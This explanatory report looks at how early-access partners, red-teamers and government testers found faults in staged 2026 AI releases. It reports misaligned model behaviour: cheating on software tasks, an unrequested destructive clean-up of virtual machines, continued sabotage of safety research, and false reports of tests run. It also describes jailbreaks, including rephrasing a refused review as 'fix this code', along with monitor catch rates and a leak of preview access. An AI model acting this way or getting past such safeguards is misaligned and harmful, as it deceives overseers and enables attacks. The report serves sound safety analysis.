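# Lighthouse customers and the staged deployment of frontier AI: what early-adopter feedback can and cannot reveal about unsafe capabilities

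## What a lighthouse customer is and how AI models are released in stages

A lighthouse customer is an early customer who accepts a new product's problems and gives the vendor candid feedback in return for early access and close support. The term is used in business, mainly in the sale of software and other technology to companies. In 2026 the leading AI developers made a similar arrangement when they released some of their strongest models first to small groups of chosen organisations.

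Developers make such a release in the hope that a few capable partners will run into a model's faults while the damage is still small. Partners will find many faults this way. If a program crashes during the working day, the vendor probably hears about it by evening. It is much less clear what partners can teach a developer about a fault that occurs once in ten million uses, shows nothing odd on the screen, or harms someone who has never heard of the product. Those are the faults to worry about in a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers.

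### The bargain

The customer provides money, a real workplace in which the product can fail, honest reports of those failures and, often, permission to use its name in the vendor's advertising. The vendor gives the customer early access, may offer better terms, and sometimes sends its own staff to work at the customer's site. This also helps the vendor, because engineers on site see faults that nobody would have bothered to write down.

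Customers agree to this because they need the product badly. The NYU Entrepreneurial Institute, which advises founders, describes early customers as people in enough pain to take a chance on an imperfect solution. *How the Lighthouse Programme changed our game*, by the software company Embeddable, says that ten companies got custom-built analytics and free use of the core product for life. In return, they gave detailed feedback throughout and let Embeddable publicise their participation.

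Some writers define lighthouse customers by the publicity they bring and leave out their feedback. In HSBC Innovation Banking's *The lighthouse customer strategy*, a lighthouse customer is one whose endorsement "will make the next ten customers easier to win". The bank's list of desirable traits includes being respected by future buyers and being willing to give references, but not finding faults. A more exact name for this role is "reference customer", which means a customer who agrees to endorse a product publicly in return for benefits such as better support or a say in the product's future.

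One company can both report faults and serve as a reference, but a vendor would look for customers who had problems for the first role and customers who had successes for the second. Ruokolainen (2008) warned in *Constructing the first customer reference* that successful references may give only a partial picture of what a start-up can do, and recommended evaluating failed cases as well. For safety, candid feedback matters more than the endorsement, which is at best irrelevant and at worst gives the customer a reason to keep quiet about faults.

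Enthusiasm for this bargain exceeds the evidence that it works. Much of the writing on lighthouse customers comes from vendors, banks and advisers. Newbert and Tornikoski (2020), in *To get out of the building or not?*, remarked that the broader advice that founders should consult customers before developing anything "lacks theoretical and empirical bases", however intuitive it sounds.

### Beta testers, lead users and early adopters

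A beta tester tries a nearly finished product before its launch, often as one of many and with little at stake. A lighthouse customer usually puts the product to real work and has closer ties to the vendor. The Learning Counsel, a trade publication for the education market, points out that some lighthouse customers are also beta testers, while others are cautious organisations that bought only because of a family connection to the founder. A few do not know they are the first customer, because start-ups dislike admitting it.

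Lead users are a more interesting comparison. They have a need that will become general in the market months or years later, and they stand to gain a lot from a solution. In *Lead Users* (1986), the economist Eric von Hippel argued that most people cannot judge a very novel product because they have no experience of the conditions in which they would use it. He proposed asking lead users, who already live in those conditions and could serve as "a need-forecasting laboratory" for market research.

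Von Hippel (1988), in *Predicting the Source of Innovation*, tried the method on software for designing printed circuit boards. With Glen Urban and a student, he picked the trend of packing ever more components onto a board and screened users by questionnaire. They contacted about 178 users and got 136 replies. A statistical grouping of the answers identified a set of users who were ahead of the rest. Of these, 87% already used surface mounting, a newer way of attaching components, compared with 56% of the others.

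Von Hippel's idea applies only partly to AI. A security team that gets a strong model in the spring may be doing what thousands of teams will do by the winter, so its troubles can help predict theirs. But von Hippel's users predict needs, which are things they want and look for, and people in a preview group don't look for dangers in the same way unless that is their job. Von Hippel also conceded that lead users are as constrained by the familiar as anyone else. The same chapter describes a 1942 experiment with water-jar puzzles, in which 81% of the people who had learned a complicated solution kept using it where a simple one would do, while nobody in the control group used it. Similarly, a bank's security staff may learn a great deal about a model's skill at hacking and nothing about its abilities in virology.

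The term "early adopter", often used as a synonym for lighthouse customer, comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who meant something slightly different by it. His book *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, sorts people by how soon they take up a new idea. The first are the "innovators", who like risk, can afford a loss and accept that some new things will fail. Early adopters come next. They are respected members of a community whom others consult before trying something, and they keep that respect by choosing carefully. Rogers describes them passing their judgments on to their peers but doesn't mention them reporting back to the manufacturer. A customer who tests a rough product is closer to Rogers's innovator, and one who lends it credibility is closer to his early adopter.

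Rogers also concluded from a large body of studies that people who adopt early tend to have more education, larger farms or companies and more specialised operations. If the same is true of the partners in an AI preview, they will cope with faults that an ordinary user could not.

### The stages of release

Staged deployment means releasing a model to successively larger groups, with a decision before each expansion. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes two ideas behind it. Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with the developer losing some control at each step towards openness. Shevlane's term "structured access" covers the closed part of the gradient, where users reach the model through an interface that the developer runs. This lets the developer monitor users, enforce rules and withdraw access, which it can no longer do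 once people can download the model itself.

Staged release is older than the current models. OpenAI was worried about misuse of its text generator GPT-2, so it released the model in four sizes between February and November 2019, with the largest last.

A strong model now typically passes through some or all of five stages: internal use, outside evaluation, a limited preview, tiers of trusted access and general release.

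During internal use, the developer's staff work with the model. They know it well and can talk to the people who trained it, though much of their use is for the work of an AI company.

Outside evaluators then try to make the model do dangerous things. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum of 20 business days for this, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found no frontier developer that appeared to have given more. The best access evaluators have had so far goes well beyond a customer's, and can include fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples) and seeing the probabilities behind each word the model produces. It matters just as much that evaluators are looking for failures, while customers are trying to get work done.

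In a limited preview, only organisations chosen by the developer or approved by a government may use the model. OpenAI limited its June 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. A developer can also admit more organisations in steps. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave a model to organisations that defend important software, began with roughly 50 partners and added about 150 in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

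Some releases called previews are ordinary commercial trials. In October, Google Cloud opened an invite-only test of three OpenAI models. EconoTimes (2026), in *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview*, reported that participants could use the models for development and internal testing but not in live services. This restriction is prudent, but it also means the test can't reveal failures that only live customers would trigger.

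Tiered trusted access lets users apply for the level of model access their work justifies. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a three-tier scheme, opened in October, that gives vetted security professionals stronger cyber capabilities and fewer blocks from classifiers. Classifiers are smaller automated systems that monitor requests and answers and block those they identify as dangerous.

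General release comes last, when anyone who accepts the terms may use the model. The stages do not always follow in order, and one model can be at two stages at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the company also made Mythos 5, a version of the same model without the strict safeguards. Partners who use the version with looser safeguards can learn what the model can do, but they learn little about how well the public version's safeguards hold.

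### Three things a preview might reveal

An unsafe capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems, whether or not anyone has asked it to yet. One convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model has the capability, but a month without reports of it is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, because users may not have asked for it.

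Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that goes against what the user or developer intended. For example, an AI agent may delete files it had no permission to touch when asked to tidy a folder, or may report that it ran tests it never ran. Every model errs sometimes, so a single case is not enough, and the developer also needs to know the failure's prevalence, which is the share of uses in which it occurs.

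A safeguard is weak if it fails to stop people from using an unsafe capability. For example, someone may find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its defences. Somebody has to attack a safeguard to learn how strong it is, and most customers never do.

Customers do notice when a safeguard blocks legitimate work. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists fewer unnecessary blocks and delays among the improvements it expected from partners' feedback, and leaves much of the search for jailbreaks to automated attacks and hired experts. That division of labour seems right, because customers will complain about a wrongful block, but an honest security engineer who gets an answer the model should have refused will see it as good service.

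An incident can fall into more than one category. If a user tricks a model into writing a working attack, the developer has learned of both an unsafe capability and a weak safeguard. If the model breaks into a system without being asked, during a routine task, it has shown both an unsafe capability and misaligned behaviour. Patching the jailbreak filter will not prevent this second kind of incident.

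### The feedback loop

For any of these to improve a model, the developer has to learn of the failure. The feedback loop has six successive steps: a failure occurs, someone notices it, recognises it as a failure and reports it, and the developer reproduces it and acts on it.

An ordinary bug might make a new invoicing program crash whenever a client's name contains an ampersand. On Monday, a clerk at a small firm, the program's first customer, tries to bill Baker & Sons, and the program crashes. The clerk notices because the window disappears, and easily recognises this as a failure because the program should not close on its own. The clerk calls the vendor and reaches a friendly engineer, so reporting the bug takes only five minutes. The engineer reproduces the crash by entering "Baker & Sons". By Wednesday the engineer has corrected the code and added a test with an ampersand, and the clerk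 bills Baker & Sons two days late.

Each step worked because the bug was common, obvious, easy to report and repeatable, and because two days' delay did no lasting harm. Even ordinary faults can go unreported. *How to sell your new product to early adopters*, a guide from Canada's business development bank (BDC), tells vendors to ask early adopters about problems, since they care more about the result and are unlikely to complain about every little glitch.

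Failures in AI models are especially hard to reproduce. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time, and an agent's mistake may depend on files that have since changed. Jailbreaks are easier to reproduce because staff can reuse the prompt that worked. OpenAI describes a rapid process in which staff reproduce a newly found jailbreak, assess it, rank its urgency, fix it and then add it to the regular tests. This process works well for failures that reach that stage, but it doesn't help with those that never do.

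Early adopters can miss a rare failure because it may never occur during the preview. If a fault occurs once in ten million requests and the preview group sends one million, it is very likely that nobody in the group will encounter it, and even observant and candid partners will have nothing to report.

Users don't notice a hidden failure. The agent writes that all tests passed, and the user accepts this and moves on. More use does not necessarily expose the problem. Anthropic says its model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. In a related kind of failure, the user sees the agent give itself wider permissions but doesn't recognise this as a failure, because they assume such tools work that way.

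Customers may readily notice and report a catastrophic failure, but by the time the developer can act, the harm is done and correcting the model will not undo it. The feedback loop was built for faults that a vendor can tolerate seeing once. Reports of near misses would be more useful to a developer, such as a report of an agent that began to wipe a live database and stopped when a password had expired. But customers also have to notice and report near misses, and a customer who has lost nothing has little reason to report one.

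## What the restricted releases of 2026 revealed

The public record of two restricted releases in 2026 shows what the developers learned from early users and what they had to learn from others. In April, Anthropic gave the organisations in Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June, OpenAI let a small group of customers use GPT-5.6 for thirteen days before its general release.

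The Glasswing partners showed clearly what their model could do when they asked it to find flaws. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's staff and outside testers produced the main published findings about jailbreaks and misaligned behaviour.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the project on 7 April. Its eleven named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits to cover participants' work. After the research preview, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

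Anthropic expected the partners to search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing their source code, secure their own devices and test systems by trying to break into them. It also expected them to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

The project had most features of a lighthouse arrangement, including early access and a subsidy, but the partners were looking for faults in their own software rather than in the model. The announcement includes no request that they record the model's misbehaviour, although their private agreements may include one. Anthropic planned to launch new safeguards for the public with a less dangerous model, an upcoming Claude Opus, and refine them there rather than through this project.

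### What the partners found

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, 45 days after the announcement. Together, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team thought the model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers.

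This is about as strong as evidence of an unsafe capability can be. The partners tested the capability directly by asking the model to find flaws in real systems they knew well, and their engineers could check each answer against the code. An attacker with the same access would presumably have found many of the same flaws.

The model's contribution is harder to measure because no comparison group of similar companies received an older model along with free credits and a month of management attention. Some of the tenfold speed-up may have come from companies putting more effort into finding flaws.

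The closest thing to a comparison between models comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is useful because the code is mostly the same from one version to the next, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Opus 4.6 may have already found some easy flaws, which would make the newer model's lead look smaller than it was, or Mozilla may have put more people and computing time into the later search, which would make it look larger.

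Partners are well placed to catch false alarms, since their engineers spend time investigating each one. But they can't tell how much the model has missed. If it finds 300 real flaws, the company doesn't know whether there were 310 to find or 3,000, and its security team will probably be too busy with the 300 to consider the question.

Real users also find uses for a model that its developer didn't list. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic had not included fraud detection among the tasks it said it expected. This use was welcome, but a developer could learn of an unexpected dangerous use in the same way, provided that a partner tried it and reported it.

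### Anthropic's own scan of open-source software

The same update also gives Anthropic's own results, which are easy to confuse with the partners'. Over several months, the company used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which have public code and are often maintained by volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

Six independent security firms, and in a small number of cases Anthropic itself, then assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical severity. The remaining 658 included 165 false alarms and 493 real flaws that were less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 to estimate that nearly 3,900 were serious flaws. This estimate holds only if the assessed cases resemble those not yet assessed.

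This is better evidence than the partners' larger number, because outsiders checked it and Anthropic published the failures along with the successes. There is no such audit of the 10,000, and Anthropic doesn't say who assigned the severity ratings. If the partners accepted the model's own ratings, a similar check might lower the ratings for a good part of the 10,000. The companies may well have checked their own code more carefully than that, but outsiders can't tell.

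Outsiders also can't examine most of the flaws. By convention, people who find a vulnerability keep it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update. This is a good rule, but it meant that in May Anthropic could publish totals and a few examples, with very little that a sceptic could test.

### Too many flaws to fix

The most useful lesson of the spring was that open-source maintainers were patching flaws more slowly than Anthropic was reporting them. Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and they had patched 75 of these. Anthropic had yet to disclose another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

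The figure of 75 is low partly because most of the 90-day windows were still open, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches that maintainers made without announcing them. But companies with paid staff patched much faster. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic had recently launched, used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches.

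A laboratory test could have measured how fast the model finds flaws, but not how many reports a tired volunteer can handle in a week. That became clear only when maintainers began receiving real reports. Most of them were not customers, and the release burdened them without their having signed up for it. Anthropic learned of this because it was writing to them directly. A person harmed by a partner's use of the model would have no such contact with the developer.

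The project changed as a result. In June, Anthropic said it would steadily shift its support from finding vulnerabilities towards disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches installed. It reported that many partners now used the model to write patches. It also added about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, to the project. Power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were better represented among them than in the first group. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

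Neither the May update nor the June one mentions any cases of the model misbehaving while a partner was using it, but a reader can't conclude from this that there were none. The partners may have seen nothing, seen something and not reported it, or reported it to Anthropic, which chose to write about vulnerabilities instead. Both updates are about cyberdefence, so misbehaviour may also just have been off topic.

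### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI did not want its limited preview, which the Trump administration had requested. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model". The administration made the request two weeks after a government directive led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline, and before officials had finished the vetting framework promised in an executive order that month.

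The preview began on 26 June. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported roughly 20 customers and described them as approved by the administration. OpenAI used softer wording, saying it had "shared" their participation with the government. The difference matters because a government that approves each customer helps decide whose feedback the developer hears. OpenAI didn't name the customers, so outsiders couldn't ask them what they had seen.

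Even the number of partners is a little uncertain. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service, but OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* lists only two access routes, its programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. The two reports of 20 may not describe the same companies.

According to that help page, customers could not apply for access. OpenAI contacted selected organisations that already had an account representative, and these organisations gave their feedback to the same representative. This is the close vendor support of a lighthouse programme, although an account representative's usual job is selling. OpenAI gave access gradually, so some partners may have had well under thirteen days. Even the full period included fewer than half of the 20 business days that the European code sets as a minimum for outside evaluators.

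OpenAI was unusually clear that it wanted the preview to test both whether safeguards constrained misuse and whether honest users could still get their work done. In the launch post, it warned that safeguards might block or delay legitimate work, especially in areas where attack and defence look alike at first, and wrote that this "is part of what the preview is designed to test".

Like most customers, these companies were better placed to report wrongful blocks than to test for misuse. A company that both the developer and the White House have reviewed has little reason to attempt a crime with the model.

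### Who found what in GPT-5.6

OpenAI published system cards, which report a developer's tests of a model, at the start and end of the preview. Comparing the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) with the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, shows which findings are new and who made them. The findings below all concern Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. A universal jailbreak is one that works across a whole class of harmful requests, and red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail.

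| Finding | Who made it | In the preview card? |
|---|---|---|
| Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products | Irregular, a security laboratory | Yes |
| Sol cheated unusually often on software tasks | METR, an independent evaluator | Yes |
| During internal use, Sol ran a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines the user had not named | OpenAI's automated monitor | Yes |
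| The best universal jailbreak from an automated search worked on 10% of tasks, and on none after fixes | OpenAI | Yes |
| Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | No |
| Every round of testing produced universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours | UK AI Security Institute | No |
| Attacks over more than a month found gaps in the safeguards, which OpenAI closed before launch | Four private red-teaming organisations | Only in general terms |

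OpenAI credits none of these to a preview partner, but the partners were at a disadvantage. The private red-teamers started on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the monitor that assessed their requests and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt, whereas a customer gets a refusal and an error message.

The jailbreaks are the most worrying entry. OpenAI had used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks and had reduced the success rate of its best one to zero. The British testers then got past the safeguards in every round. They had more inside information than a real attacker would, so their speed overstates how easily an outsider could do the same. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI gives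 no dates for these rounds, so they may have taken place before the preview, during it or both.

The simulated network attack provides a comparison that the preview lacked, because two models attempted the same task. Sol finished it in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5, the previous model, in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally able models would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about 7% of the time by chance, so the result only suggests that Sol is more capable. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access and told it to attack.

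One change of wording may reflect this. In the preview card's section on cyber training, OpenAI described models as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them "in real attacks". In the same section of the final card, it described them as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out autonomous attacks from start to finish "against hardened targets". The new wording is a narrower reassurance and is more consistent with the British result. However, OpenAI kept the older wording in the introduction, so the change may have been a routine edit.

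The final card also adds the British institute's tests for misaligned behaviour. Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples from the institute's cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. When the institute placed Sol partway through work where sabotage of safety research had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, the same as GPT-5.5.

Much else stayed the same between the two cards, including OpenAI's own results on misaligned behaviour. The monitor for dangerous cyber activity caught 81.6% of the test cases in the first card and 80.6% in the second. But OpenAI concluded in the first card that its safeguards were sufficient for the preview period, and in the second that they were sufficient for general release.

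### Did the partners' complaints change anything?

The partners' feedback may have helped reduce needless blocking, but the public can't tell. OpenAI didn't publish how many requests its safeguards wrongly blocked during the preview or how many complaints it received. In the final card, Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology requests, against 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But the same figures appear in the preview card, so OpenAI had them before the partners could have contributed. They also cover only the model's own refusals and leave out the classifiers around it, which caused the delays OpenAI had warned about.

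If anything, OpenAI emphasised caution at general release. It wrote that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and conceded that this would cause friction for honest users. It let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. A frustrated partner might have asked for this option, and it would be useful to know whether one did.

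The partners' views were only one influence on the release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration approved the release after meetings with the company and additional testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Altman later spoke of "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Government testers, British testers, private red-teamers, staff and customers all worked on the same model within a few weeks, so an outsider can't tell which changes the customers prompted.

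Both developers decided what the public would learn. OpenAI sensibly withheld details from its internal safeguards report that might help attackers, and Anthropic had good reasons for keeping unpatched flaws secret. But each company also had a commercial interest in its model looking powerful and its release looking careful, so the least flattering material, such as the jailbreaks that took hours and the maintainers who wanted fewer reports, is probably the most reliable.

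The general release on 9 July went beyond what the partners had tried. They had used the models through the programming interface and Codex. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* that the public also got them in ChatGPT. On the same day, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers information from a user's connected apps and files and can work across web, phones and computers. A partner could have built something similar, but the preview didn't include ChatGPT Work itself, and the product's first users were the general public.

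### Trusted access after general release

Both companies reserved some capabilities for users they had vetted. For ordinary users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, safeguards block large automated searches for vulnerabilities and attempts to chain several flaws into one attack. Members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme face fewer restrictions for verified defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or checking that a patch works.

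Individuals join by verifying their identity, and organisations can apply for whole teams. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable cyber models. OpenAI still monitors members and refuses them the highest-risk kinds of help.

Membership did not give anyone access to the GPT-5.6 preview, a separate programme with its own list of participants. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in October that its preview partners, the Glasswing members, would move to the "Specialized Access" tier of its own trusted-access scheme.

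### The circle leaked on the first day

A limited preview is supposed to give developers and defenders time by restricting a dangerous model to a few trusted users, but the restriction on Mythos Preview failed immediately. On 21 April, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed a report that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and had used the model regularly in the two weeks since.

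The group's method was not very sophisticated. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and so already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was, with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' systems.

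The evidence that this happened is fairly strong, since screenshots and a live demonstration backed up the account (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The evidence that it did no harm is weaker. The claim that the group avoided cybersecurity work came from Bloomberg's source, and someone who had used the model to break into a company would be unlikely to admit it. However, the group was apparently using the model where it was running, so Anthropic could stop them, which makes the incident far less serious than the theft of a copy.

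David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports his reasoning. If each person with access had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with 200 people and about 95% with 3,000. The true odds are unknown, but a preview described as having 50 members can include far more than 50 people who could let an outsider in.

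Lindner went further and inferred that China must already have the model too, but the article contains no evidence of this. The general argument also doesn't quite fit this case, since the group got in through a contractor rather than a partner company.

When Anthropic expanded the project in June, each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. This rule should make leaks from partners less likely, but it looks incomplete because it would not have stopped the group in April, which got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

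## Customer reports: who notices a problem, who reports it and to whom

A partner who finds a fault in a model has to decide whether to report it, and to whom. In June 2026, Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's general release. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive told the US government. By Friday night of the same week, Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone.

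Amazon was an unusual customer. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. It was also one of the first Glasswing partners, supplied Anthropic with chips and computing power, sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and made its own AI models. An investor would rather keep a fault quiet, a competitor might want it made public, and a reseller has to worry about what its customers do with the model. Because Amazon had all three roles, its motives can't be inferred from its actions alone.

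### Who had tested the safeguards

The Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for the kind of security work that Fable 5's new classifiers block. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Anthropic offered them an upgrade to Mythos 5, the version without those cyber safeguards, so the partners as a group did not test Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists the outsiders who tested those defences: the UK AI Security Institute, participants in a bug bounty run with the security company Gray Swan, and three firms, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE. It also mentions an unnamed partner, which may have been a Glasswing member.

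Some customers had early access to Fable 5. In Anthropic's launch post, the payments company Stripe reported that the model had compressed months of engineering into days, and the trading firm IMC reported that it did very well on nearly all of the firm's trading-analysis tests. These companies were testing whether the model was good at their work. Anthropic didn't mention any of them trying to get around the safeguards.

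The British institute needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its staff could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. The public part of the bug bounty, which used an older model with similar safeguards, drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. ALICE couldn't get the model to complete any of its assigned tasks, but it noticed inconsistent blocking of borderline requests that could serve either attack or defence. Amazon got past the safeguards through roughly the same weakness.

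Anthropic had directed most of these testers to tasks it wanted the safeguards to block, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. This is a sensible way to test for the worst outcomes, but these tasks all look like crimes, whereas Amazon's researchers succeeded with a request that programmers routinely make.

### "Fix this code"

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the fullest public description of Amazon's method. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the security company's founder, to review the findings. She writes that the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but when they then asked it to "fix this code", it did. The researchers used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that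 test whether the patches work.

A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to learn where the weaknesses are. A script that tests a patch may also be a starting point for one that exploits the flaw.

Ordinary customers would probably never have reported this, because it would have looked like good service to them. Amazon's researchers recognised a failure only because they had first asked for a security review, been refused and looked for a way around the refusal.

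### From a phone call to a shutdown

According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and the two spoke the same day.

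A Politico source cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) gave a different account of how this began, saying that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, Amazon's warning was closer to a commissioned test than to a customer's complaint, and we can learn less from it about what customers will report without being asked.

At least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The public doesn't know what those companies reported. They may have found problems of their own or heard about Amazon's, so their calls may not be independent evidence.

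On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. a formal directive arrived that barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

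The government's warning was much less useful to Anthropic than Amazon's. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. That gave engineers little to work with, but Anthropic could examine the problem because it also had a written report, which it believed to be the basis of the directive.

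### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon has said very little in public. It would not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested the model, and said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Amazon's researchers described a bypass that gave users information they could use in a cyberattack. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models were a concern. That suggests Amazon did not see Fable 5 as uniquely dangerous, although the government then restricted only Anthropic's models.

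The administration considered the bypass a threat to national security. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had then reluctantly acted. He also called the issue serious but easy to resolve. Another source complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic.

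Officials may have had other reasons for alarm. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was for this, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the results of its later tests of other models on the same material. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

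Moussouris went further and denied that this was a jailbreak at all. Defenders need to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, so on this view the model was working as intended. Moussouris knows the field well, having created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounties. Anthropic chose Moussouris as the reviewer but was not paying for the review, Moussouris told The Atlantic, as Willison (2026) notes. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris wrote that the other signatories had not read Amazon's report, so they could judge how common such capabilities were but not what Amazon had found.

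The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the demonstrations in the report were minor, but it doesn't show that the bypass was minor. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which many models can find, so their test could not have revealed whether "fix this code" would also get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can. That is a reasonable worry, because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. A better experiment would ask Fable 5 and a weaker model to fix code with very obscure flaws. If only Fable 5 succeeded, the bypass would be useful to an attacker.

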